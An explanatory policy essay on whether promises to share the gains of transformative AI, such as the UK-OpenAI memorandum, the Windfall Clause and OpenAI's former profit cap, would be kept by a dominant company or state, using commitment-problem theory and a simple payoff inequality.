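# Promises to share the gains of transformative AI, and whether a dominant promiser would keep them

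## Why a promise to share is hard to keep once the promiser is dominant

In AI policy, benefit sharing means efforts to bring the gains from AI to people outside the few companies and countries that build the most capable systems. AI developers and governments have variously promised money, access to their models, and help with the chips and data centres needed to run them. Most of these promises are about a time when AI is worth far more than it is now. By then, the company or state that made the promise may need nothing from the people it promised to help.

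The UK holds a promise of this kind. On 21 July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the UK's then technology secretary, Peter Kyle, signed a memorandum of understanding, which OpenAI (2025) linked to the British government's wish to use AI for "shared prosperity". Under the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2025), the two sides would look for uses of advanced models in government and business, and might explore a role for OpenAI in the zones the government had set aside for data centres. The memorandum is "voluntary, not legally binding", according to its closing lines.

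A more concrete plan followed in September 2025, when OpenAI announced in *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025) that its models would run on computing power in the UK. Nscale, the data-centre company in the partnership, said OpenAI would "explore offtake" of up to 8,000 Nvidia chips in the first quarter of 2026, and that the number might grow to 31,000. In April 2026 OpenAI paused the project. Its spokesperson blamed energy costs and regulation, but said in *OpenAI hits the brakes on Stargate UK infrastructure project* that the company was still delivering on its commitments under the memorandum. By October OpenAI had not taken up the chips, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Reportedly Pulls the Plug on UK Supercomputer Unveiled During Trump's Visit* (2026), though it said it was still exploring the project.

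It is hard to accuse OpenAI of breaking its word by pausing UK Stargate, because it had mostly promised to explore things. Semafor's *OpenAI pauses UK Stargate project* reported the pause alongside other cutbacks at a company under growing pressure from Anthropic, Google and Meta. This was an ordinary commercial retreat, made easy by loose wording, and had nothing to do with dominance. A harder case would be if, in 2035, OpenAI or the US government standing behind it controlled AI that no rival could match, and a British minister asked for the prosperity to be shared. What would the minister already need to have for that request to succeed?

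Transformative AI means AI that changes economies and power on the scale of the industrial revolution. It could arrive without making anyone dominant, since several companies in several countries might have it at once and undercut each other's prices. A decisive advantage is a lead so large that no other actor, or group of actors, can force the leader to do anything. Nobody knows whether any company or state will get that far, but a promise to share becomes hard to enforce well before that point, and harder as the lead grows.

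It also depends on what the promiser has offered. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), distinguish three forms of benefit sharing:

- Resources are the inputs to AI: computing power (which the field calls compute), data, skilled people and knowledge of how to train models.
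- Access means use of finished systems, through applications, through an interface by which customers' software calls a model on the developer's machines (an API), or through open models that anyone can download.
- Money means a part of company profits, or of the tax revenue that AI brings in.

Clare, Manning and Dennis, summarising the report, give examples of each. These include a shared pool of compute modelled on CERN, the particle-physics laboratory that a group of states funds; lower prices for AI services in poorer countries; and a bond that would buy shares in AI companies and pay the dividends out internationally.

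Some benefits are easier to take back than others. Justen (2024), in *Sharing the AI Windfall*, points out that a government could end API access at any time but would struggle to recover money it had already paid, and concludes that revocable benefits need more credibility behind them. Future payments are also revocable. Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are the hardest to take back, because anyone with a copy and enough chips can keep running the model. But Justen classes a gift of weights as power-sharing, which changes the balance of power between giver and recipient, rather than benefit-sharing, which leaves it roughly unchanged. A leader will presumably be slowest to offer what it could never withdraw.

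### The commitment problem

A commitment problem exists when a promiser sincerely makes a promise that is no longer in their interest to keep when it falls due. The other side can usually foresee this and discounts the promise, so the two may lose a bargain that both wanted.

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the idea its modern form in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), where he argued that the ability to bind oneself is a source of strength. He noted that companies benefit from their legal right to be sued, because nobody would lend to a company that no court could reach. He also described a kidnapper who would like to release his victim but fears that the victim will identify him. The victim sincerely promises to keep quiet, but once he is free he will have every reason to talk. Schelling's solution is for the victim to confess to a disgraceful act, or commit one in front of the kidnapper,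 so that the kidnapper can still hurt him after the release. A dominant promiser is in the freed victim's position, so the recipients of its promise need leverage over it that lasts after it stops needing them.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when both could avoid the losses of war by settling on terms close to its likely result. One of his answers is that a shift in power can make a promise unreliable. A state that expects to be much stronger in a few years can promise its neighbour not to exploit the new strength, and both would prefer a kept promise to a war. But no authority above the two states can enforce the promise, and once the state is stronger it will demand better terms. The neighbour may therefore choose a war at today's odds over a peace that will keep getting worse, even if neither side is foolish or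 malicious.

Robert Powell worked out the conditions more generally in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). Peace preserves what fighting would destroy, and the two sides can divide what is saved. The rising state can make concessions today to keep its neighbour from attacking, but it has only so much to concede today, and its neighbour has little reason to trust its promises about tomorrow. Concessions can be enough to prevent war if power shifts slowly, but not if it shifts in one step by more than peace saves.

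Middle powers will not go to war over a share of AI profits, so these models apply only in part, but Powell's point about pace still holds. Recipients can renegotiate each year and collect their share in instalments if the lead grows gradually, but they have to rely entirely on promises about the future if it comes suddenly. Fearon's logic applies fully to a case Justen raises, in which a Chinese government that expected the United States to keep sole control of a powerful AI might attack American data centres before the lead became unassailable. Britain or South Korea would react more mildly. They could spend heavily on their own models, sign up with a rival supplier, or refuse to give anything up in exchange for the promise.

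The English Crown seems to have solved this problem after the Revolution of 1688. In *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), Douglass North and Barry Weingast describe how the Stuart kings had forced their subjects to lend them money and repaid it when it suited them. Charles II suspended most payments to his bankers in 1672. After the Revolution, Parliament controlled taxation and monitored the Crown's spending, judges gained independence from the king, and any king tempted to cheat knew that his predecessor had just lost the throne. Because the Crown could no longer default at will, people lent to it. By North and Weingast's figures, its debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, while the interest it paid fell from 14 per cent in the early 1690s to between 6 and 8 per cent at the end of the decade. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh dispute the size of the effect.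 In *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt* (2006), they found that British borrowing costs stayed high and unstable for decades after 1688 and moved with wars more than with reforms.

Even on the generous reading, the Crown accepted its limits when it was weak and needed money for a war with France. Parliament, which held it to the bargain, sat in the same capital and could cut off its taxes. A foreign government with a promise from an American AI company has no comparable leverage over that company.

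The closest international case is in G. John Ikenberry's *After Victory* (2001), which studies states that have just won a great war and could dominate the others. It argues that after 1945 the United States tied itself into NATO and new economic institutions that gave weaker allies a voice. In return, it got an order that the allies accepted and that would keep serving American interests after American power declined. So a victor can restrain itself without being forced to. But Ikenberry's victor does so to protect its interests for when it is weaker, and the United States of 1945 also needed allies against a Soviet rival. A leader that expects AI to keep it ahead permanently has neither motive for restraint.

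### When keeping the promise pays

Most of this fits into one line. Each year the promiser weighs what it would save by breaking its promise against what the breach would cost it, and it keeps the promise if

c ≤ d(V + L) + R

Here c is the cost of keeping the promise for a year, and d, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight the promiser gives next year relative to this one. V is the value of the trade, supplies, cooperation and goodwill that others would withdraw in response to a breach. L is the expected legal or political penalty, and R is the value the promiser places on keeping its word. V and L are scaled down by d because those losses begin only next year, once others have noticed the breach and reacted. Both include losses in later years, as the promiser would value them next year.

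Suppose, for illustration, that c = 5 and d = 0.9. While the promiser still depends on others, let V = 6 and L = 2, and suppose it has no scruples, so R = 0. The right-hand side is 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, which is more than 5, so it keeps its word. Now suppose it pulls so far ahead that others have little left to withdraw (V = 1) and no court or legislature will act against it (L = 0). The right-hand side drops to 0.9 + R, and the promiser breaks the promise unless R is at least 4.1. Its character is the same in both cases, but it has lost most of its other reasons to keep the promise.

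Even if the dominant promiser valued next year as much as this one (d = 1), R would still have to reach 4 for it to keep the promise. Impatience can break a promise long before anyone is dominant. With V = 6 and L = 2, any d below 0.625 is enough, and a company short of cash or a government close to an election might well have a d that low. A penalty that survives dominance would keep the promise even if the promiser had no conscience, since an L of about 4.6 is enough at V = 1 and R = 0. The Windfall Clause, a contract to give away part of any extreme profits, is an attempt to create such a penalty, and joint ownership is an attempt to keep both V and L from collapsing.

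V differs from one recipient to the next. Dennis and colleagues note that the US government has had to coordinate its chip export controls with Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, because the supply chain runs through them. Those countries have something to withdraw, but Kenya, for example, has much less, so the same pledge could hold for one country and fail for another. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, therefore advise middle powers to look for such chokepoints, which they think are most valuable in the futures where AI threatens middle powers most. But very capable AI might help the leader design around its suppliers, which would shrink V just as the promise came due.

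An outside option, meaning what a party can get if the deal fails, also helps keep V high. Business Standard's *As US and China form AI blocs, countries increasingly torn between them* recounts that Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, the US-led group on AI supply chains, and three weeks later became a founding member of China's World AI Cooperation Organisation. The US State Department has since indicated that members of Pax Silica cannot take a substantive part in rival initiatives and still count as trusted partners. If that policy holds, countries must give up the alternative that made the promise worth keeping in order to gain access. Dennis and colleagues describe a bargain with the same flaw, in which leading states share their gains so that others will cut back their own AI investment, on the condition that the commitments are credible. A recipient that accepts gives up part of its V on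 the first day and collects the benefits later. Dennis and colleagues also warn that if a leading state withdrew benefits that others had planned around, it could leave them more dependent than they were before.

Ordinary tools can give a state more to lose by breaking a promise. Justen lists a record of kept promises, outside inspection, small reversible steps, treaties that Congress ratifies, and penalties agreed in advance, perhaps with valuable assets held in escrow by a neutral party and forfeited on default. But Justen concedes that all of these may eventually fail, when advanced AI might let the leading state break nearly any commitment and lose little by it. If other states merely expect this, they may refuse a deal today that they would otherwise have liked.

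### Why a dominant promiser might pay anyway

A dominant promiser might still keep its promise, because giving gets easier as the giver gets richer. An actor that had captured a large part of a much bigger world economy could give away one per cent of it and hardly notice. In the example above, the promiser would keep a promise that cost 0.9 a year instead of 5 even once it was dominant and R was zero. This argument works best for money, but even there it is weaker than it seems. However rich the promiser is, it compares the cost of paying with the consequences of not paying, and if there are no consequences, the smallest competing use for the money is enough reason not to pay. The argument also does not cover the other forms of sharing. Sharing compute and the best models would reduce the leader's lead, and greater wealth would not make that easier to accept.

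A dominant power may also want others to accept its position, since resentful people are harder to rule. Dennis and colleagues suggest that a United States with an extremely dominant position in AI might share benefits even with competitors, in restricted and conditional ways, to reassure them that their basic economic and security interests were safe. That would produce some sharing, but it might not be the sharing that was promised. The giver would choose the recipients, amounts and conditions, and might get all the goodwill it wanted by giving a fraction of what it pledged. Reassuring rivals is also most useful while they can still do harm. Dennis and colleagues list coercion among the dangers of benefit sharing generally, and one would expect it when a giver no one can challenge attaches conditions to its gifts.

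Domestic courts and voters are probably the best reasons for optimism. A company that dominates its foreign competitors is still subject to the law of its own country, and an American judge can order it to pay what it owes under a contract. But the judge needs definite terms and a claimant with the right to sue, and the UK memorandum provides neither. Courts are less help when the promiser is a government, because legislatures can change the law and states have wide immunity from suit. Voters might hold a government to a generous promise out of decency or pride, but the recipients do not vote in its elections, and the people who do may prefer to keep the money at home.

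The leaders may also sincerely intend to share. OpenAI writes in *People must remain in control of the future* that it wants many companies to succeed "rather than a race in which one company should emerge as the sole winner", and adds that in September it paused training of its most capable models even though this hurt its competitive position. That is some evidence, from an interested party, that the company will accept a competitive disadvantage for a stated principle, although the principle there was safety, not sharing. Sincerity alone cannot settle the matter, since a commitment problem arises even when the promise is sincere. Chief executives and presidents leave, and their successors may not share their conviction. Recipients also cannot observe R, and every promiser has a reason to claim that its R is high.

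The party with the conviction to share may also not be the one that decides. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, extended access to Mythos, its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that less than two weeks later the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign access. The government later lifted the order, but while it was in force, Anthropic could not give the fifteen countries access even if it wanted to.

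### Five questions for any promise

Nobody can measure V or R for an actor that does not yet exist, so the inequality cannot show whether a promiser would keep an actual pledge. Its terms do suggest what to look for in the wording of a promise and the arrangements around it.

1. Who is owed? Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, argue that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who did nothing to create it. They leave open how to deliver on that claim. As a moral position it may be right, but "everyone" cannot file a complaint. A promise is stronger if it names a state, a fund or a class of people with standing to object.

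2. How much, in terms a court could apply? A percentage of a defined profit, a number of chips or a price for access would do. "Shared prosperity" would not, and neither would an undertaking to explore. Vague amounts also make it easy for the promiser to pay a little and call the promise kept.

3. Who decides that the moment has come? Many pledges fall due only on some event, such as the arrival of AI above a certain capability or of profits above a certain size. If the promiser is the judge of that event, it can keep finding that the event has not happened yet.

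4. Who can enforce? The answer might be a court, a regulator, a treaty body, a co-owner with a vote, or a supplier that can stop deliveries. It has to be someone who can impose a cost, since a body that can only publish its disappointment adds very little to L.

5. Does enforcement survive the promiser's dominance? An enforcer may come to depend on the promiser for its budget, its chips or the AI models it works with, and a domestic court is of limited use if the government can legislate around it. Some arrangements lean on an enforcer less than others do. Chips that already stand in the recipient's country, with copies of the weights to run on them, go on working after the promiser has changed its mind, at least until the hardware wears out or the models fall too far behind to matter.

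## The Windfall Clause, a contract to give away extreme profits

*The Windfall Clause*, a GovAI report by O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), proposes that AI companies sign a contract now to give away part of their profits if those profits ever become enormous. Unlike OpenAI's memorandum with the UK, the contract would specify a sum, a due date and someone who could sue. The report roughly defines a windfall as an annual profit above 1 per cent of gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world economy produces in a year.

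Cullen O'Keefe, the report's lead author, described the idea's origins in a Future of Life Institute podcast, *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe* (2020). The phrase "windfall clause" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. O'Keefe's colleagues at Oxford had liked the idea for some time but had not pursued it, because they were unsure whether directors could sign such a contract without breaching their duty to shareholders. O'Keefe looked into the question as an intern in 2018 and concluded that they could. OpenAI helped fund the report, and O'Keefe was working there by the time it came out.

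### Why a company would sign early

The clause costs little to sign while nobody expects to owe anything under it. O'Keefe and colleagues consider a company that in 2019 has a 1 per cent chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards. On their proposed scale, it would then owe about $488 billion a year. Discounted at 10 per cent a year, these payments, continued forever, are worth about $65 billion in 2019, so a 1 per cent chance of owing them has an expected cost of about $650 million. Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave away about two-thirds of that in cash. A board could treat the clause as a very large but familiar kind of corporate charity, and hope in return for public goodwill, easier recruitment and a lower risk that a government will seize its assets.

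American company law also favours signing early. Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, lets directors make gifts if they reasonably believe that the company benefits, and courts judge the decision by what the directors knew when they made it. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the clause to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005. He later made $5.3 billion before tax from them, which would have been an absurd salary for a company worth $100 million, but the grant was reasonable when Facebook made it. Shareholders who object have roughly three years from the signature to sue, so they would probably have lost their chance to stop the payments by the time a windfall arrived.

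O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge a drawback to this logic. The better a company's chance of a windfall, the more it can expect to pay under the clause, so willingness to sign is evidence that the company does not expect to win. If signing is voluntary, the first companies to sign may be those least likely to owe anything. The proposal works best if all the serious contenders sign before any of them pulls ahead, which becomes harder to arrange with every year of AI progress.

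### The brackets, and who would owe money now

The sum owed depends on pre-tax profit as a share of that year's GWP. O'Keefe and colleagues offer four brackets as an illustration. As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profit inside its bracket. The dollar amounts below use the World Bank's estimate of GWP in 2024, about $111 trillion.

| Profit as a share of GWP | In dollars, at 2024 GWP | Share of that slice to give away |
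|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1% | up to $111 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $111 billion to $1.11 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.11 trillion to $11.1 trillion | 20% |
| above 10% | above $11.1 trillion | 50% |

A company whose profits equal 2 per cent of GWP would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1 per cent of GWP, 1 per cent of profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent of GWP, and 20 per cent of profits between 1 and 2 per cent of GWP. The total is 0.009 + 0.2 = 0.209 per cent of GWP, or about a tenth of its profits. The amount owed never jumps as profits rise, so a company never has a reason to stop just short of a threshold.

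The 1 per cent bracket raises little money. O'Keefe and colleagues include it to get companies used to paying and recipients to set up their procedures while the stakes are low. The payments would also help in court, because a company that had already made them could hardly argue that it never meant the contract to be binding. They think a company is unlikely to jump from the first bracket to the third. If one did, it would miss this practice, and the clause would face its first real test when the company had the most to gain from breaking it.

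In their comparison of 2018 profits, only Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, had reached the second bracket, and Apple's profits were about 0.06 per cent of GWP. By 2024 Apple had reached it too, with about $123 billion before tax in its financial year, as had Alphabet, Google's parent, with about $120 billion. Under the clause Apple would have owed about $120 million and Alphabet about $85 million, while Aramco, with profits of roughly $200 billion before tax, would have owed some $900 million. Microsoft fell just short of the bracket. Nvidia made about $84 billion in the year to January 2025 and has grown so quickly since that it has very probably reached it. OpenAI and Anthropic would owe nothing, because even their revenue is below the threshold. No company is close to the 20 per cent rate. In late 2024 the Future of Life Institute's *The Windfall Trust* estimated that the most profitable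 company in the world was several hundred billion dollars short of it.

Alphabet could start practicing for large payouts immediately, but a start-up that went from losses to dominance in a few years might not get that practice.

All of this is hypothetical, because no AI company is publicly known to have signed a Windfall Clause. OpenAI's profit cap and Anthropic's grant of shares come closest. In *The Missing Institution*, Yelizarova writes of "reviving" the clause, which suggests that nobody adopted it. She was a founding researcher of the Windfall Trust, a non-profit that grew out of the proposal.

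### Who would get the money

The company signs its contract with a distributor, a body that receives the money and spends it. The distributor has standing to sue if the company breaks its promise. O'Keefe and colleagues sketch three kinds of distributor. One is a fund whose expert managers make grants wherever the grants would do the most good. Another is a trust with every living person as an equal beneficiary. The last is a group of teams using AI to pursue the UN's development goals, under a board that might include governments, AI companies, development experts and elected representatives.

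None of these gives a state a claim of its own. A fund that sought the most good per dollar would spend nearly everything in the poorest countries, and South Korea or Canada might get almost nothing, even if AI had badly disrupted their labour markets. O'Keefe and colleagues recognise this political problem and suggest that the clause could guarantee each country a yearly amount, perhaps in proportion to its population. They leave open whether the money should be distributed by state, per person or by need. A middle power that wanted a share would have to negotiate for it while the distributor was writing its rules.

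The company's home government is free to tax the windfall first. O'Keefe and colleagues accept this, and tentatively recommend that a suitable tax replace the payments so that the company does not pay twice. They would want an independent global body to decide which taxes qualify, since a national tax would mostly benefit that nation's own citizens. If Washington taxed the windfall heavily and that tax replaced the payments, British and Kenyan recipients would lose their money without anyone breaking the contract.

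### Ways out of the contract

A company might avoid paying the windfall by moving profits between subsidiaries, as multinationals already do to avoid tax. O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the parent company sign and that the contract count the profits of every company it controls, wherever they arise. A company might also pay the windfall out to its shareholders before the distributor could collect. O'Keefe and colleagues say this would be illegal, because a company may pay dividends only out of its surplus, and a binding debt reduces the surplus. That argument fails if the clause turns out not to be binding when the money falls due.

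A signatory could also sell its AI to a company that never signed. The reply is that the sale price counts as profit, so the distributor would get its share, and that shareholders would lose money if the signatory sold the AI for less than it was worth to the signatory.

This is convincing if everyone knows what the AI is worth, but it does not cover an early sale. Suppose a company has a one in ten chance of making $5 trillion in a single year, and otherwise makes nothing. At 2024 GWP it would owe about $788 billion if it succeeded, so the distributor's expected payment is about $79 billion. If the company instead sells the AI now for $500 billion, a fair price for that gamble, all of the money falls in the two lowest brackets and the company owes about $4 billion. The buyer owes nothing, even if the AI succeeds.

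The easiest way for a developer to avoid paying, without any legal maneuvering, is to spend all its revenue on training its next model, because the clause counts only profit. O'Keefe and colleagues leave the accounting of reinvested profits to later work. They consider tying the payments to the company's market value, which managers could not push down without angering shareholders, though a company might then have to pay in a year when it made no profit. Yelizarova judges the original version "likely insufficient" because companies can shift, hide or reinvest profits and put off reaching the payment threshold indefinitely.

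In a 2020 critique, since published as *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, the AI safety researcher Jan Leike pointed out that people must write the clause today on a small budget, and that it must then withstand a search for loopholes by a company with trillions at stake. In his example, drafting costs $10 million and the windfall is $10 trillion, so the company can outspend the drafters by a million to one. In the McLibel case, where McDonald's sued two campaigners who represented themselves, the ratio was below a thousand to one. Leike said he made up the numbers in his example, and the $10 trillion is too high for the illustrative brackets, under which a company with $11 trillion in profits would owe about $2 trillion at 2024 GWP. The ratio would still be 200,000 to one. A commenter on the post replied that legal spending has diminishing returns, since at some point the judge and the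 evidence matter more than another billion dollars of lawyers. That is probably right about a trial, but less so about finding a loophole beforehand, because the company needs only one that works.

A company might benefit from even a clear breach. In *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a law student who shelved the project in 2023 considers how an English court would respond. The usual remedy is damages, but a court ignores losses it considers remote speculation. If a company sold its technology before the windfall arrived, the distributor would have to convince a judge that a windfall had been a real prospect, and most of the evidence would be on the company's servers. The court could instead order the company to keep its promise, but it generally will not if the promise was a pure gift, if money would be an adequate remedy, or if an innocent buyer would suffer. A rational company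 would therefore breach and risk going to court.

To fix these problems, the post suggests that the distributor give something in return for the promise and that a panel of experts chosen in advance value any loss. It also suggests that the company promise shares instead of cash, because English courts regard some shares as irreplaceable and are more willing to order their delivery. Some of these fixes might fail too. For example, a court could strike out a term that set huge damages for a loss that might never happen.

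The criticism is strongest for breaches that come before the windfall. Once a windfall is in the accounts, the contract's formula fixes the sum, and the distributor can sue for it as a debt, which English courts enforce without asking whether anyone foresaw it. American law also looks fairly helpful to the distributor at that stage. O'Keefe and colleagues note that American courts have traditionally favoured charitable pledges and often enforce them even when the donor gets nothing back.

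Careful drafting might close most of these gaps, but it cannot make a company obey a judge. A company that owed serious money under the clause would by definition be among the most powerful organisations in the world. O’Keefe and colleagues say it might win every case, find loopholes that nobody foresaw, or bribe and threaten judges, witnesses and legislators. They suggest choosing courts with a long reach, making the company pay the distributor's legal fees, giving the distributor a stake in the company, and giving it any AI that would help the company in litigation. But paying the fees and handing over its best legal tools to an opponent would be further promises the dominant company had to keep. O’Keefe and colleagues admit that they can reduce the danger only a little, and that no contract can solve the larger problem of preserving the rule of law.

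### Would companies want to leave before the race ends?

In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack study another risk, that companies might sign the clause and then want to withdraw once they learned who was ahead. They add the clause to an earlier model of AI races by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman.

In that model, each of n companies has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a company down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's s is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's safe victory is worth 1 − e, where e is the enmity between companies. When e = 0, a company values a rival's safe victory as much as its own, and when e = 1, it values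 a rival's safe victory no more than a disaster.

Suppose the companies know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. To overtake, the runner-up must cut its safety to just under s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety, and its expected payoff is then about s − Δ. If it accepts defeat, it gets (1 − e)s, where e is the level of enmity. It will accept defeat as long as s is no more than Δ/e, so Δ/e is the safest the leader can be without being overtaken. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety of 0.4, and there is a 60 per cent chance of disaster. If the lead is at least as large as e, the leader can be completely safe.

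Under the clause the winner gives away a share τ of the prize. Bova and colleagues also assign the companies a donation enmity, written e_wc, for how much they dislike the causes that get the money. The difference between winning and losing shrinks from e to (1 − τ)e, so the runner-up has less reason to cut corners, and the leader's safety rises to

s = Δ(1 − τe_wc) / ((1 − τ)e), up to a maximum of 1.

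If the companies pledge half the prize and e_wc is 0.2, the leader's safety in the example rises from 0.4 to 0.72. Its expected payoff rises from 0.4 to about 0.65, even though it will give away half of its winnings, because it is much more likely to have any winnings. The runner-up also gains.

In Bova and colleagues' main example, with two companies, μ = 2 and e = 0.5, companies that do not yet know who is ahead do better by pledging the whole prize than by having no clause if e_wc is at most about 0.4. The companies' gain from the clause grows as the race gets more dangerous. Companies that already know who is ahead often have a stronger incentive to join, and Bova and colleagues conclude that "firms rarely wish to withdraw their support" after learning each other's capabilities.

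The conclusion holds for close, crowded races but is doubtful for others. A leader whose margin is at least e would be completely safe without any clause, so it would lose τe_wc under one with no gain in safety, and would rather have none. The leader with the most reason to leave is therefore the one nearest to a decisive advantage. With capabilities spread evenly, the chance of a lead of at least e is (1 − e/μ)ⁿ, which is 56 per cent in the main example with two companies, 24 per cent with five and 6 per cent with ten. Bova and colleagues list the case of the leader who is already safe, but their comparison of early and late clauses averages over all possible leads, which hides how common this case is when only two companies are racing.

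The model also ends when someone wins, and it assumes the winner pays. Bova and colleagues mention that a winner might be able to disrupt legal proceedings, but answer that companies have a strong incentive to find credible ways of committing themselves. Companies may still not find one, and the safety gain depends on it. If the runner-up thinks there is only a one in five chance that the winner will pay, a pledge of half the prize counts as a pledge of a tenth. The leader's safety then drops from 0.72 back to 0.44, which undoes most of the benefit years before any payment is due.

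Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause should take effect only if every competitor has signed. This makes sense for a company afraid of being the only one to give, but it lets a single American or Chinese developer block the clause. Bova and colleagues also assume that winners and losers value the donations equally. The post *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* argues that the clause would mainly benefit the managers of the winning company and concentrate power in their hands. If managers could steer the donations, they would value them more than their rivals did, so winning would stay attractive and the clause would lose much of its calming effect on the race.

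### Trusts and dividend funds

Later work has moved from the company's promise to the fund that would receive the money. By late 2024 the Future of Life Institute was turning its research on a Windfall Trust into a separate non-profit. The planned fund would belong to all of humanity, receive its money through Windfall Clauses, and pay an income to the poorest people first and eventually to everyone. Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust* lists the legal forms under study: a Swiss association, a Guernsey trust, a Gibraltar or Singapore company limited by guarantee (one with members instead of shareholders), and a waqf, the perpetual endowment of Islamic law. These forms would settle who owns the fund and who can sue its managers, but none of them obliges an AI company to contribute.

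The Windfall Trust now does more modest work. *Planning for the AI-Powered Economy with Windfall's Adrian Brown*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, introduces it as a "policy accelerator" that prepares governments for AI's economic effects. In *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*, the OpenAI Foundation likewise offers to fund the design of new ways to share AI's gains, but does not commit OpenAI's future profits.

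*The AI Pledge for Humanity* asks people who profit from AI to support an AI dividend, a permanent and unconditional income for everyone. It has more than 1,000 signatories, including the economist Vernon Smith and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who promise to "invest meaningfully" from their AI earnings. The text sets no percentage or deadline and gives no recipient a right to sue, so it is less binding than the 2020 contract.

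Yelizarova looks for sources of money that depend less on goodwill. Governments could tax the gains from AI and pass part of the revenue to an international fund, but taxing a powerful domestic industry is already hard, and sending the proceeds abroad would make it harder. AI developers could require companies that replace much of their workforce to pay into a fund in return for access, but every developer would have to impose the same condition. The fund could also own shares, which are harder to evade than a promise of profits. O'Keefe and colleagues had already suggested bonds that turn into shares when a windfall arrives. However, the fund would have to acquire the shares early and guess which companies will matter. O'Keefe and colleagues would also make the shares non-voting to avoid legal complications, so the fund could not make a board pay dividends.

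The beneficiaries need a secure claim too, and Yelizarova compares two existing dividends. Alaska pays every resident a yearly sum from its oil fund, typically $1,000 to $2,000, but residents own no share of the fund, and the state can cut the payment when its budget is short. The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians pays its members $3,000 to $6,000 twice a year from casino revenue, and tribal law protects their entitlement. Alaskans can at least vote out politicians who cut their payment, but most beneficiaries of a global fund could not.

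## OpenAI's Charter, profit cap and Foundation

In 2019, a year before O'Keefe and colleagues published their report, OpenAI limited what its investors could earn and promised everything above the limit to the nonprofit that controlled the company. In October 2025, after a year of negotiation with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, it removed the limit and gave the nonprofit shares instead. OpenAI had no decisive advantage at the time. It needed more capital than it thought it could raise on the old terms, and it changed the promise legally, with the nonprofit's agreement.

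### The Charter and its legal force

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. In an early email quoted in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, Sam Altman imagined a project in which "the tech belongs to the world via some sort of nonprofit". The federal judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers reviewed the founding papers for a January 2026 ruling (FindLaw, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*) and found that the founders had agreed not to organise the lab for anyone's private gain.

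In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI turned these aims into principles for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI commits to using any influence over AGI "for the benefit of all" and states that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". If another safety-conscious project with compatible values gets close to AGI first, OpenAI commits to "stop competing with and start assisting this project".

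A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to put someone else's interests before one's own, but humanity cannot go to court to enforce one, and a statement of principles on a company's website is not a contract. The Charter got its legal force later, when OpenAI set up a for-profit company and wrote into its operating agreement that the mission and the Charter's principles "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". The nonprofit's board managed that company, and state attorneys general supervise the boards of charities, so an attorney general could in theory have taken action against a board that ignored the Charter.

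The Charter's clause about helping a rival would have been hard to enforce, because OpenAI would judge whether the rival shared its values and how close it was to AGI. The Charter's example of a trigger is "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", and two competing labs are unlikely to agree on those odds. OpenAI has since published a new set of principles, in April 2026, which leave out the promise to step aside, according to a comparison on index.vn. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June. The mission statement in the nonprofit's tax filings has also shrunk. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) notes that the 2024 version is a single sentence about AGI benefiting all of humanity, with no mention of safety.

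### A limit of 100 times

By 2017 the founders doubted that donations could pay for AGI. In March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit company, OpenAI LP, under the nonprofit's control. Its investors and employees could earn a return up to a limit, and the nonprofit owned everything above it. For the first round of investors the limit was 100 times their money, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If that stake would otherwise have earned $5 billion, the nonprofit would have received the other $4 billion.

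Later investors accepted lower multiples. According to Gonzalez Rogers's ruling, Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 with a right to profits of up to $20 billion, $2 billion in 2021 for up to $12 billion, and $10 billion in 2023 for up to $60 billion. The 2023 limit was to rise by 20 per cent a year from January 2025. If that increase compounds, the limit would reach about $1.1 trillion by 2040. The annual increase therefore weakened this part of the promise without breaking it.

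The overall limit was also high from the start. An OpenAI representative testified that the company had set it "north of $250 billion", and that investors had to receive that much before the nonprofit shared in the rest. $250 billion is about two years of Apple's current pre-tax profits. But above the limit, the promise was far more generous than the Windfall Clause, whose top bracket takes half.

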